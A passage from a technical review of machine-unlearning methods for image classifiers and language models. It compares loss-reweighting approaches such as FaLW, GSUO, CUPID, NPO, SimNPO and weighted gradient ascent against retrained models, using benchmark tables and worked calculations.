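| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
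| 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

At the estimated target of 0.60, the weight is 1, so the image still gets the full push of the original method. The push weakens only below the target and never changes direction, so FaLW slows an overshoot but cannot reverse one by itself.

The estimated target can also move, because it comes from the model being unlearned. If the run damages a whole class, the unseen images of that class lose probability along with the forgotten ones. Their mean falls, so a forgotten image that has dropped far below its true target can still look normal for its class. Soft weights have the opposite weakness because they stay fixed as the model changes.

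### Tests on uneven forget sets

The main version of FaLW trains forget images on random wrong labels, as Graves and colleagues did, while also training on the retain set. Yu and colleagues compared it with SalUn, which also uses random labels but changes only half of the model's weights, selected by the size of their gradients. They made a ResNet-18 forget 30% of CIFAR-100. The number of forget images from the k-th most common class is proportional to 1/k^γ, so γ = 0 gives equal numbers and a larger γ makes the forget set more uneven.

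The average gap in the results is the mean distance from the retrained model on four measures: forget-set accuracy, retain-set accuracy, test-set accuracy and a membership inference score.

| γ | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: SalUn | Forget accuracy: FaLW | Average gap: SalUn / FaLW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.11% | 56.93% | 59.09% | 1.55 / 0.68 |
| 1/4 | 57.13% | 55.19% | 57.73% | 1.54 / 0.91 |
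| 1/3 | 56.29% | 54.00% | 56.13% | 1.54 / 0.86 |
| 1/2 | 50.36% | 48.47% | 50.76% | 1.19 / 0.93 |
| 1 | 19.30% | 21.75% | 19.69% | 2.04 / 0.93 |
| 3/2 | 4.43% | 5.75% | 4.64% | 1.22 / 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.82% | 4.79% | 2.96% | 2.29 / 1.30 |

FaLW came closer to retraining at every level of imbalance. SalUn forgot slightly too much when γ was 1/2 or less and too little when it was 1 or more. The average gap is weaker evidence than four separate measures would be, because the retrained models' membership inference scores equal 100% minus their forget accuracy, so forget accuracy counts nearly twice.

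The most uneven tests are also close to a different task, forgetting whole classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, but at γ = 2 the formula would take about 9,000 from the most common class. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they handled this limit. Nearly all the forget images probably came from classes with few or no training images left, because the retrained model classified only 1.82% of them correctly. A retrained model can't recognise a class it has never seen, so the target probability for such an image is close to zero and over-unlearning is almost impossible. This would explain why SalUn's error changes from too much forgetting to too little.

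### Rare classes are over-forgotten

By contrast, classes that are rare in the forget set lose few images, so a retrained model still recognises them well and their forget images have high targets. A method that pushes every forget image towards a wrong label would probably overshoot on these classes.

Yu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happened. In one sentence they write that growing imbalance worsens under-forgetting in the middle and rare classes. Elsewhere, including in their discussion of the plots for SalUn, they describe severe over-forgetting of rare classes. Their test of the balancing factor settles the question for FaLW. It gives the difference in forget accuracy from the retrained model, in percentage points:

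| γ | Balancing factor | All forget images | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | No | 0.18 | 0.51 | −9.98 | −12.19 |
| 3/2 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.69 | −8.04 | −9.46 |
| 2 | No | 1.08 | 1.22 | −12.56 | −18.76 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.14 | 1.33 | −10.71 | −13.04 |

The overall figure of 1.14 is FaLW's 2.96% minus the retrained model's 1.82%, so a negative number means lower accuracy than after retraining. Both the rare and the middle classes are over-forgotten. The sentence about under-forgetting is a mistake.

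The balancing factor helps, but accuracy on the rare classes is still 9 to 13 points too low. As with the stereotype scores, the overall average can be nearly perfect despite these large errors because most of the forget images come from common classes. At γ = 3/2, an overall figure of 0.20 is possible only if about 95% of them do.

FaLW helped gradient ascent much less than it helped random labelling. In a milder test, with γ = 1/4 and 20% of CIFAR-100 in the forget set, it reduced random labelling's average gap from 5.70 to 1.17, but gradient ascent's only from 19.07 to 16.47. Without FaLW, gradient ascent barely forgot anything, with a forget accuracy of 95.2% compared with 62.1% after retraining. FaLW, which can at most double an image's weight, lowered this only to 89.7%. It also lowered retain accuracy from 96.7% to 90.6%, further from the retrained model's 99.95%.

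Gradient ascent sometimes overshoots in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, with γ = 1/2 and 40% of the data in the forget set, it lowered accuracy on the forget set to 58.7%, below the retrained model's 65.9%. No test shows whether FaLW would have corrected that overshoot.

### Slowing the push or replacing it

Datamodel matching replaces the forget loss with a target that can raise or lower an output, whereas FaLW keeps the forget loss and scales it. FaLW is easier to add to an existing method and needs only a validation set, but it assumes that the model's output on an image stops changing once that image's weight is small.

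Hayes and colleagues tested a stricter version of that assumption on PaLM 2, a language model that they had trained to memorise 100 random strings. At each unlearning step, they excluded every string whose probability had already fallen to the average for models that had never seen it. (They call the method gradient ascent in the text but descent on the retain set in a caption, though the retain set would have no forget strings to exclude.) Many of the excluded strings kept losing probability. They think the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. They ended the run when more than half of the strings were excluded, and their membership inference attack was still more than 75% accurate.

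Images of one class share features, though they may resemble each other less than random strings do. Updates for an image's neighbours can therefore lower its probability even when its own FaLW weight is near zero, and only the retain term can raise it again. A two-sided target would counteract the drop directly.

The two methods also differ on images whose probability should rise. Yu and colleagues prove that removing a single sample from the training data cannot raise the model's probability for that sample if training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The proof does not extend to each member of a larger forget set. If the set contains a correctly labelled cat image and several mislabelled near-copies, deleting all of them could raise the model's probability for the correct label. Datamodel matching can represent this increase with negative coefficients, but FaLW can only lower the probability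 or leave it unchanged.

Yu and colleagues did not include datamodel matching among their nine baselines, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods. Both are methods for deletion, not for correcting a bias.

### Estimating the target for an atypical image

A class mean is a reasonable target for an image that is typical of its class, but it can be too high or too low for others. The class in the earlier example has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Its forget images might include an easy photograph that a retrained model would recognise with a probability of 0.95, and an unusual one that the original model had memorised and a retrained model would recognise with a probability of only 0.10.

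When the easy image reaches its true target of 0.95, FaLW still gives it a weight of 1.94 and keeps pushing it towards the mean. The odd image needs to fall much further, but its weight is already down to 0.09 when it reaches 0.30. The estimate therefore risks over-unlearning easy images and under-unlearning unusual ones, which are often the ones that most need deleting because the model memorised them.

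The weakness comes from using a property of the group as a target for each image. Properly forgotten images should, as a group, have the same spread of probabilities as unseen images, but this doesn't determine what probability any one image should have. The choice of distribution matters less, since both the normal and the beta distribution give every image in a class the same target. Yu and colleagues tried the beta distribution because, unlike the normal, it stays between 0 and 1, but the average gap on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.33 to 1.06, which they attribute to less stable weights.

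Attacks on unlearned models work better when they account for differences between images. Hayes and colleagues compared a standard attack, which applies one rule to all images, with an attack that builds a separate rule for each image from models trained with and without it. Against SCRUB and another strong unlearning method, the standard attack was less than 55% accurate. The individual attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. A class-wide target can likewise make forgotten images look normal as a group while individual ones remain easy to identify.

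Datamodel matching is better suited to atypical images because its coefficients include each image's contribution to the model's output on that image. The coefficients are still estimates from a linear model, but KLoM measures the result separately for each image. Yu and colleagues instead report accuracies for whole forget sets and groups of classes, where pushing an easy image too far and an unusual one not far enough can produce errors that cancel out.

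## Image classifiers: forgotten images sorted by confidence, sharpness or order

The main version of datamodel matching trains thousands of extra models to predict a target for each image. Sorting the forget images into a few groups and treating each group differently takes much less compute. Researchers have sorted them by the model's confidence and by how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change. Others keep the plain ascent update and change only the order in which they apply it to the images.

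The confidence-based method comes with a theorem that seems to contradict Qiao and colleagues' claim about borderline samples. According to the theorem, treating all forget samples equally makes the model forget those near the decision boundary too little and the confident ones too much.

### Two targets, chosen by confidence

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GSUO. When the forget set is drawn at random from all classes, GSUO uses the original model's confidence to divide the images into high-confidence "normal" samples and low-confidence "boundary" samples.

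The target for a normal image mixes the original prediction with a uniform distribution over the C classes:

target = α × original prediction + (1 − α) × 1/C

A smaller α means stronger forgetting. With ten classes and α = 0.9, an image whose true class had a probability of 0.99 gets a target probability of 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901 for that class. The true class is still the most likely, so the model should still recognise the image, but less confidently.

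For a boundary image, the target is a typical prediction for a different class. Li and colleagues average the internal features of some retained images from each class, find which other class has the average closest to the boundary image, and use the model's prediction for that average. If the image is a cat that looks a little like a dog, the model learns to treat it as a typical dog.

They move these images across the decision boundary on purpose because they expect retraining to do the same. Yoo and colleagues' plots of image features give some support for this expectation. High-confidence images form tight clusters, while low-confidence images lie at the edges and mix more with other classes after retraining.

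GSUO trains the model towards both kinds of target, then fine-tunes it on the retain set to repair any damage. The targets can raise a prediction as well as lower it, so they can correct an overshoot, which the weights used by Yu and colleagues cannot do.

Two kinds of target may still be too few. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) reports how confidently 128 models classified CIFAR-100 images outside their training data. It groups the images by average confidence as easy (27.5%), moderate (51.7%) or hard (20.8%). Yoo and colleagues also found that the images a retrained model still classifies correctly are spread evenly across the original model's confidence range. Some low-confidence images should therefore stay on their own side of the boundary, but GSUO moves them all.

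### A small gap between forget and test accuracy

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues removed 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, about 10% of the training data, from a ResNet-18.

| | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget accuracy | Forget–test gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.29% | 80.80% | 98.34% | 17.54 | – |
| Retrained | 98.61% | 80.61% | 81.24% | 0.63 | 230 s |
| Gradient ascent | 97.50% | 79.54% | 96.32% | 16.78 | 1 s |
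| SCRUB | 93.93% | 78.22% | 89.48% | 11.26 | 12 s |
| GSUO | 99.50% | 82.08% | 82.25% | 0.17 | 7 s |

A retrained model has seen neither the forget images nor the test images, so its accuracy should be about the same on both. GSUO's gap between the two accuracies is 0.17 points, the smallest in the table, including the retrained model's. This doesn't make GSUO a better deletion than retraining, because its accuracy is 1.0 point above the retrained model's on the forget images and 1.5 points above on the test images.

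The gap was wider in the other three tests: 0.69 points for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, 1.6 for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Unlearning also lowered the VGG-16's retain accuracy from 99.5% to 87.0% and the transformer's test accuracy from 89.0% to 85.1%.

A small gap is also weak evidence about individual images. GSUO changes the class of boundary images but not normal ones, so the share of images labelled "boundary" largely determines the forget accuracy. About 16% of the forget images must change class to lower it from 98.34% to 82.25%. Li and colleagues do not give the confidence threshold that separates the two groups. A user could adjust this threshold until forget accuracy matches test accuracy, even if the images that change class are not the ones that retraining would change.

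Membership inference attacks test individual images. A simple attack based on the loss did little better than guessing against GSUO. Li and colleagues also used U-LiRA, the stronger attack from Hayes and colleagues that builds a separate rule for each image. Its AUC was 0.749, where chance is 0.5, so it ranked a forgotten image and an unseen one in the right order about three times in four. GSUO still had the best result among the approximate methods, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short of retraining. The target for normal images may be partly responsible. Mixing in a uniform distribution lowers the model's confidence, but retrained models stay highly confident on most of the images that the original model was surest about.

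Li and colleagues also tested whether GSUO needs both targets. They report that treating every forget image as normal left a gap of 13.03 points, and treating every one as a boundary sample left 15.07. The second figure is hard to explain, because forget accuracy was 98.8%, and it should have been very low if the model had learned to put every forget image in another class. Fine-tuning on the retain set probably doesn't explain this, since it raised forget accuracy by less than four points in the full method. Perhaps the researchers updated only one group in each test. In that case, the ablation shows that GSUO has to act on both groups, but not that the groups need different targets.

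### Does equal treatment forget boundary samples too little?

Li and colleagues support their design with a proof. They define a sample's memorisation as the size of the parameter change that removing the sample would cause, and approximate it by the length of the sample's loss gradient. Boundary samples have long gradients, so by this definition the model has memorised them strongly.

They then consider one ascent step with equal weights. Because the boundary samples' gradients are so much longer, they dominate the average:

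parameter change ≈ step size × share of boundary samples × g_b

Here g_b is the average gradient of the boundary samples. Li and colleagues conclude that the step forgets these samples too little because the average direction may not suit any particular sample, the step has to be small to protect the retain set, and gradients near the boundary change quickly. Normal samples lie in a flat region of the loss, and according to the proof, a step driven by the boundary samples moves the normal samples out of that region.

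The equation itself suggests that boundary samples are affected most. To a first approximation, a sample's loss rises by the dot product of its gradient and the parameter change. Averaged over each group, with g_n as the average gradient of the normal samples, this gives:

rise for boundary samples ≈ step size × share × |g_b|²

rise for normal samples ≤ step size × share × |g_b| × |g_n|

If g_b is 45 times as long as g_n, the loss on boundary samples rises at least 45 times as much.

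The proof relies on higher-order terms to reverse this. But with two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5, where the boundary samples are. Suppose a step lowers two samples' logits by 2 each. A sample that starts at p = 0.99 falls to 0.93, and its loss rises by 0.06. One that starts at p = 0.55 falls to 0.14, and its loss rises by 1.35. The confident sample's logit would have to fall by 5.7 for its loss to rise as much. That could happen in a deep network, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

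The proof also leaves out the retrained model's probabilities, which are the targets for unlearning. Suppose retraining would give the confident sample a probability of 0.95 and the boundary sample 0.10. If unlearning leaves them at 0.93 and 0.14, the confident sample has overshot slightly and the boundary sample has fallen slightly short. The theorem predicts this pattern, even though the boundary sample moved much further. If the boundary sample's target were 0.30, both would have overshot.

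If the two samples instead do not affect each other at all, the first section's formula gives 3.5 units of ascent for the boundary sample to reach 0.10 and 82 for the confident sample to reach 0.95. A run long enough for the confident sample would push the boundary sample's logit to about −80. The pattern that Li and colleagues call inevitable in fact depends on how strongly the samples move together, what their targets are and when the run stops.

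### Memorised and entangled images are harder to forget

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, ranked training images by Feldman's memorization score. They built forget sets from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest, and unlearned each set separately. The figures are accuracies on the forget set:

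| Data set and memorisation | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Ascent with retain term | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, low | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 73.6% | 92.9% | 88.1% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10, high | 23.4% | 85.1% | 48.4% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100, low | 99.9% | 90.6% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 52.6% | 82.0% | 54.3% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, high | 2.6% | 62.6% | 5.6% | 39.8% |

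Memorised images are harder to forget because retraining without them changes the model's predictions for them much more. For the least memorised images, leaving the model unchanged is close to a perfect deletion.

Gradient ascent forgot far too little of the highly memorised images. On CIFAR-100 it also forgot too much of the barely memorised ones, reducing accuracy on them to 90.6%, compared with 99.9% after retraining. Running it for longer would not have been a good solution, because retain accuracy had already dropped from almost 100% to 80.6% by the time accuracy on the highly memorised CIFAR-100 images reached 62.6%. This fits Li and colleagues' point that protecting the retain set limits how large the step can be. Ascent's results on the highly memorised sets are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 15 points either way.

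Models also tend to be less confident about memorised images. Zhao and colleagues found that a confidence-based score that takes little compute had a rank correlation with memorisation of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. Their results therefore give some support to the theorem's conclusion, but not to its explanation. Each forget set contained only one kind of image, so memorised images could not have pushed the others too far. The original models also classified at least 99.9% of the highly memorised images correctly, so many of these images may have had predictions secure enough to resist ascent despite ranking low in confidence.

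Random labelling, by contrast, matched retraining on the highly memorised CIFAR-10 images but forgot far too much of the others, so overshoot depends on both the method and the image.

Zhao and colleagues identify a second source of difficulty, entanglement, which is how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's feature space. They measure it by dividing the spread within each set by the distance between the sets. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), a vision transformer had to forget aquarium fish but not other kinds of fish. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on aquarium fish to zero, and among the retained images it did the most harm to those most closely related to aquarium fish.

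Zhao and colleagues score each method by multiplying three numbers, each of which is 1 minus the difference between the unlearned model's accuracy and the retrained model's on the forget, retain or test set. A perfect match scores 1. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent scored 0.929 with low entanglement, 0.887 with medium and 0.766 with high. Leaving the model unchanged scored 0.944, 0.928 and 0.759, so ascent was worse than doing nothing at low and medium entanglement and only slightly better at high. Because the unchanged model's score also falls, part of the trend comes from the larger change that the entangled set requires. The researchers also did not fully separate entanglement from memorisation, since all three of their memorisation groups were fairly entangled with the retain set.

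### How much of the conflict remains

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers define "borderline" differently. In logistic regression, the samples that Qiao and colleagues call borderline tend to be ones the model classifies with high confidence, which Li and colleagues would call normal. The two papers then agree that equal treatment pushes weakly influential samples too far, although one measures influence on the parameters and the other measures influence on a fairness metric.

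They disagree about samples that are both boundary and borderline, like the third loan applicant in the first section. Li and colleagues would expect ascent to forget this applicant's record too little, while Qiao and colleagues would worry that it overshoots.

Whether ascent should flip a prediction depends on the purpose of unlearning. If an applicant has asked for their record to be deleted and retraining without it would flip the prediction, ascent should flip it too. If the purpose is to correct a bias, that particular prediction doesn't have to flip, and many such flips could overshoot by pushing the gap between two groups past zero.

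For this reason, GSUO's target for boundary samples would be a poor choice for correcting the income classifier. The classifier has only two classes, so the nearest other class is always the opposite prediction. If the forget set contained many high-earning men near the boundary, GSUO would train the model to treat all of them as typical low earners, regardless of how this affected the gap between men and women.

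Even for deletion, Zhao and colleagues' experiments still conflict with the logit calculation on one point. In the experiments, gradient ascent removed too little of the influence of memorised images, which tend to have low confidence, but the calculation predicts that low-confidence samples overshoot first in a long run. Researchers could test this by unlearning a mixed forget set and comparing each image's probability after every step with its average probability in several retrained models.

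### Weighting images by sharpness

Evidence from biased image collections suggests that models forget images near the boundary faster. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how models forget a whole class when its images nearly always share a misleading feature. In the Waterbirds data, for example, the type of bird is linked to the background. They built training sets in which 99.5% of a class's images followed such a pattern and the rest broke it.

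When Kwon and colleagues applied gradient ascent, the loss rose much higher on the images that broke the pattern than on those that followed it. Later in the run, the loss on the pattern-breaking images dropped sharply. They think ascent had mostly removed the model's reliance on the background, so the model got better at recognising water birds on land even though it was supposed to be forgetting water birds. To check, they trained a simple classifier to predict the background from the model's internal features, and it was much less accurate after ascent.

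Their remedy, CUPID, starts by measuring each forget image's sharpness, which is how much its loss rises after a small step in the direction of its own gradient:

sharpness = loss(parameters + η × g / |g|) − loss(parameters)

Kwon and colleagues set η to 0.001. With a step this small, sharpness is approximately η × |g| unless the curvature is extreme, so it mostly measures the length of the gradient. Sharp images are therefore much like Li and colleagues' boundary samples. The pattern-breaking images tended to be sharper, and the model forgot them more readily under ascent, at least at first. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Li and colleagues' theorem.

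CUPID estimates the direction that removes the bird rather than the background by averaging the gradients of the sharpest 5% of forget images. It splits the overall forget gradient into a part along this direction and a remainder. It then updates the half of the parameters that matter most to the sharp images with the first part, multiplied by sharpness, and the other half with the remainder.

The sharp group only roughly approximates the set of images that break the pattern. Those images are just 0.5% of the forget images, so they can make up at most a tenth of the sharpest 5%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the group is mixed, but found that smaller, purer groups worked less well. They suggest that the ordinary images make the estimated direction more stable.

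To test the weights, they removed the multiplication by sharpness and kept the rest of the method. The figures match their results for the Waterbirds test set, in which half of the images break the pattern:

| | Accuracy on forgotten class | Gap between the two kinds of image | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.49% | 43.37 | 99.30% |
| CUPID without sharpness weights | 17.77% | 35.54 | 99.91% |
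| CUPID with sharpness weights | 6.02% | 12.06 | 100.00% |

Without the weights, the accuracy gap between the two groups is exactly twice their average. Because the groups are the same size, the model must have recognised 35.5% of one and none of the other. The weights cut the 35.5% to about 12% and left the other group at zero, so all of the improvement came from the group that the model had failed to forget.

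This comparison isolates the effect of the weights better than Qiao and colleagues' tests of soft weighting, because nothing else in the method changes. Removing the weights also changes the overall size of the update, but that probably matters little because Kwon and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the update to each parameter.

CUPID can lower accuracy on the retained classes. On BAR, a set of photographs in which people's actions are linked to places, it cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 3.75%, compared with 30.26% for gradient ascent. But accuracy on the other classes was 88.2%, compared with 90.6% after ascent and 93.8% after retraining.

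Strong weights are also safer here than in other tasks, because the model has to forget an entire class, so no prediction can fall too far. If a user wanted to delete only some images of water birds, the same weights could easily overshoot.

### The same images in a different order

Giving forget samples equal weight does not guarantee that they are treated equally. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026) shows that the order of the samples can change the outcome even when the samples and the amount of optimisation stay the same. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, sorted orders led to markedly different balances between forgetting and retention, while random orders gave widely varying results. This held whether the researchers sorted images by uncertainty, loss or gradient length.

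An update that averages over the whole forget set has no order, but in practice, people usually process the images in small batches. Each step then changes the gradients for the next. If H_B is the Hessian of sample B's loss, a step on A followed by a step on B changes the parameters by approximately

η g_A + η g_B + η² H_B g_A

In the reverse order, the last term is η² H_A g_B. The two results usually differ, and the difference grows with the square of the step size η.

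A model with a single parameter w shows how large the effect can be. Suppose w starts at 2, and samples A and B both belong to the positive class. A has a feature value of 1 and B has a feature value of 2, so their logits are 2 and 4 and their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98. The model takes one ascent step on each, with a step size of 10:

| Order | w after first step | w after second step | Final probability of A | Final probability of B |
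|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.81 | −2.51 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| B, then A | 1.64 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

If the less certain sample, A, goes first, its step is large and also lowers the model's confidence in B. B's step is then about nine times as large as it would have been at the start. If B goes first, its step is small and w moves much less overall. With a step size of 1, the order hardly matters, and w ends at about 1.84 either way.

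Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, recommend the second approach, processing forget samples from low to high uncertainty so that those with the largest effect come last. In tests on images and text, models still forgot the chosen samples and kept more of their performance on the retain set than with a random order. The method needs no retained data during the ascent, so it adds little overhead to plain gradient ascent. But a better balance between forgetting and retention does not mean that the model treats each forget sample as a retrained model would.

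Zhao and colleagues had already tried a similar idea. They split a forget set of 3,000 images into three equal groups by memorisation and unlearned the groups one after another, starting with the least memorised. This raised their combined score from 0.802 to 0.879 for gradient ascent with a retain term on CIFAR-10. Splitting the set at random lowered the score to 0.632, so smaller groups alone do not explain the gain.

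The best order seems to depend on the method. Zhao and colleagues compared the result of a membership inference attack on the unlearned model with its result on a retrained model. With SalUn on CIFAR-10, forgetting the least memorised images first was better, with a difference of 0.031 instead of 0.221. SalUn initially forgot too much of these images, and the later steps undid some of that. With ascent and a retain term on CIFAR-100, forgetting the least memorised images last was better, with a difference of 0.022 instead of 0.059. In both cases, the two orders had similar accuracy scores, so the effect would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

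The order of the original training also affects unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), language models that went through the same training stages in different orders responded differently to the same unlearning. This happened with both gradient ascent and NPO, in experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's theory implies that a method cannot always match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forget set and ignores how the model was trained.

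## Language models: forget losses that weight samples and tokens

In a language model, each forget sample is a string of tokens, and plain gradient ascent raises the loss on all of them with equal weight, from a person's name to a comma. Researchers have proposed many forget losses that vary the weight instead, some by sample and others by token, and most reduce it as forgetting proceeds. This prevents much of the damage that plain ascent does to the rest of the model, but it can leave the forgotten text easy to relearn.

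### How ascent collapses on TOFU

Many of the comparisons use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the answers, its only source of information about these authors, and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Producing a retrained model takes little compute here, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient ascent with a retain term on LLaMA-2 7B and measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the rest. Unlearning 1% of the data lowered extraction strength from 0.855 to 0.094 on the forget answers, but also from 0.853 to 0.482 on the retained ones. Unlearning 10% lowered it to zero on the forget answers and 0.210 on the retained ones.

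TOFU's measure of deletion, forget quality, is the p-value of a test that compares the relative probabilities the unlearned and retrained models assign to correct and wrong answers. A value near zero means the two models clearly differ. With a 10% forget set, forget quality fell from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ before gradient ascent to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰ after it. By this measure, ascent moved the model further from the retrained one.

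Without a retain term, the model can collapse completely. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes results on MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. Retrained models still scored 31.7 on questions about the removed articles and 30.3 on questions about the books. After plain gradient ascent, the models scored zero on both, and on questions about the material they were supposed to keep.

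### NPO slows down samples that have already fallen

Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO), the forget loss in BiasUnlearn, in 2024 to prevent this collapse. It adapts direct preference optimisation by dropping the preferred response and keeping only the unwanted one. For an answer with current probability p and original probability p₀, the loss is

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p₀))

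where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO multiplies the sample's ascent gradient by

weight = 2r / (1 + r), where r = (p / p₀)^β

With β = 0.1, the weight changes as follows:

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | r | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

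Every sample starts with a weight of 1, so NPO begins as uniform gradient ascent. The weights differ only after the samples' probabilities have fallen by different amounts.

The two methods should therefore give similar results in a short run. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tested both for 50 steps on a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. Of the 150 problems in the forget test, the model solved 45 before unlearning, an average of 38.3 after gradient ascent, and an average of 39.7 after NPO with β = 0.5. Each average covers three runs, and the difference between the methods is smaller than the spread among the gradient ascent runs.

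NPO weights a sample by how far its log-probability has fallen from its starting value, not by how far it still has to fall. Suppose a retrained model would give one answer a log-probability 2 lower than the original model does, and another answer a log-probability 30 lower. When the first answer reaches its target, its weight is still 0.90, so its log-probability keeps falling. The second answer's weight is only 0.10 at its target. NPO limits how far the first answer overshoots, but it also slows the second before it has fallen far enough.

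Length also affects the weight, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. At the start, a 40-token answer contributes four times as many token gradients as a 10-token answer, all at full weight. Once every token's log-probability has fallen by 1, the totals have fallen by 40 and 10, and the weights are 0.04 and 0.54. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens gives a push of 1.4 for the long answer and 5.4 for the short one, so the long answer now gets about a quarter of the short one's push.

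### SimNPO removes the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) traces these problems to NPO's use of the original model as a reference. Because the weights all start at 1, NPO does not distinguish strongly memorised answers from weakly memorised ones when it most needs to, and it spreads its effort badly between them. The paper's alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference and averages the log-probability over the answer's L tokens. Without an optional margin term, its weight is

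weight = (1/L) × 2s / (1 + s), where s = p^(β/L)

p^(1/L) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose two answers of equal length have means of 0.9 and 0.3. With β = 2.5, the value in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning*, their weights before the division by L are 0.87 and 0.09. At the first step, SimNPO therefore gives the well-memorised answer more than nine times the weight of the other, while NPO would give both a weight of 1.

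SimNPO cannot tell an answer that the model knows only by heart from one that a retrained model could still guess from other knowledge.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained model when forgetting 5% of TOFU. Yang and colleagues found the opposite with LLaMA-2 7B, where forget quality on the same task was 0.052 for NPO and 0.00012 for SimNPO. Differences in tuning may explain such reversals. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned each method separately and found that several older ones did much better than earlier papers had reported.

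Results on MUSE also vary with the data. Each cell gives the score for reproducing the forgotten text, then for answering questions about it, then for answering questions about retained material:

| | News | Harry Potter books |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 / 64.4 / 55.5 | 99.7 / 47.1 / 69.1 |
| Retrained | 20.2 / 31.7 / 56.0 | 14.5 / 30.3 / 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
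| Gradient difference | 32.5 / 34.8 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.4 |
| NPO | 29.1 / 32.9 / 46.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 / 60.4 / 50.1 | 22.0 / 30.1 / 60.1 |

On the books, SimNPO came close to the retrained model, while NPO far overshot it. On the news articles, NPO's question score nearly matched the retrained model's, and SimNPO had hardly forgotten anything.

NPO also overshot on the news articles, despite its good question score. MUSE includes a privacy score that should be near zero. The original model scored −98.7 because an attacker could easily recognise the articles as training data. After NPO the score was +108.9, so the articles now looked much less like training data than articles the model had never seen. An attacker could use this difference to identify them, as with the images that SCRUB forgot too thoroughly.

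### Weights that follow each token's probability

Gradient ascent increasingly emphasizes tokens that the model has already unlearned, which Wang and colleagues call the inverse-confidence effect. Their fix, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's gradient by p^β, where p is now the token's current probability. Setting β = 1 cancels the factor of 1/p that causes the effect.

WGA with β = 1 reduces the push on a token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p), which is small when the model is nearly certain of the token and small again once the token has become unlikely. If only that token's logit changes, the ascent needed for each stage of forgetting, in the units of the first section, is:

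| Change in the token's probability | Plain ascent | WGA, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.5 | 102.6 | 108.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 2.5 | 94.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 2.3 | 904.6 |

The weight makes little difference to how long a confident token's probability takes to fall to 0.5. After that, each further tenfold drop takes almost the same time under plain ascent, but under WGA each eventually takes about ten times as long as the one before. Under WGA, a token whose probability falls early therefore stays within a moderate range while the others catch up.

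WGA has no reference model, so it also avoids NPO's dependence on the starting point. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, arrive at a similar weight by another route. They object that NPO's fixed reference becomes less informative as the model moves away from it, and replace the reference probability with 1 minus the model's current one. The resulting weight on each token is

weight = β p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

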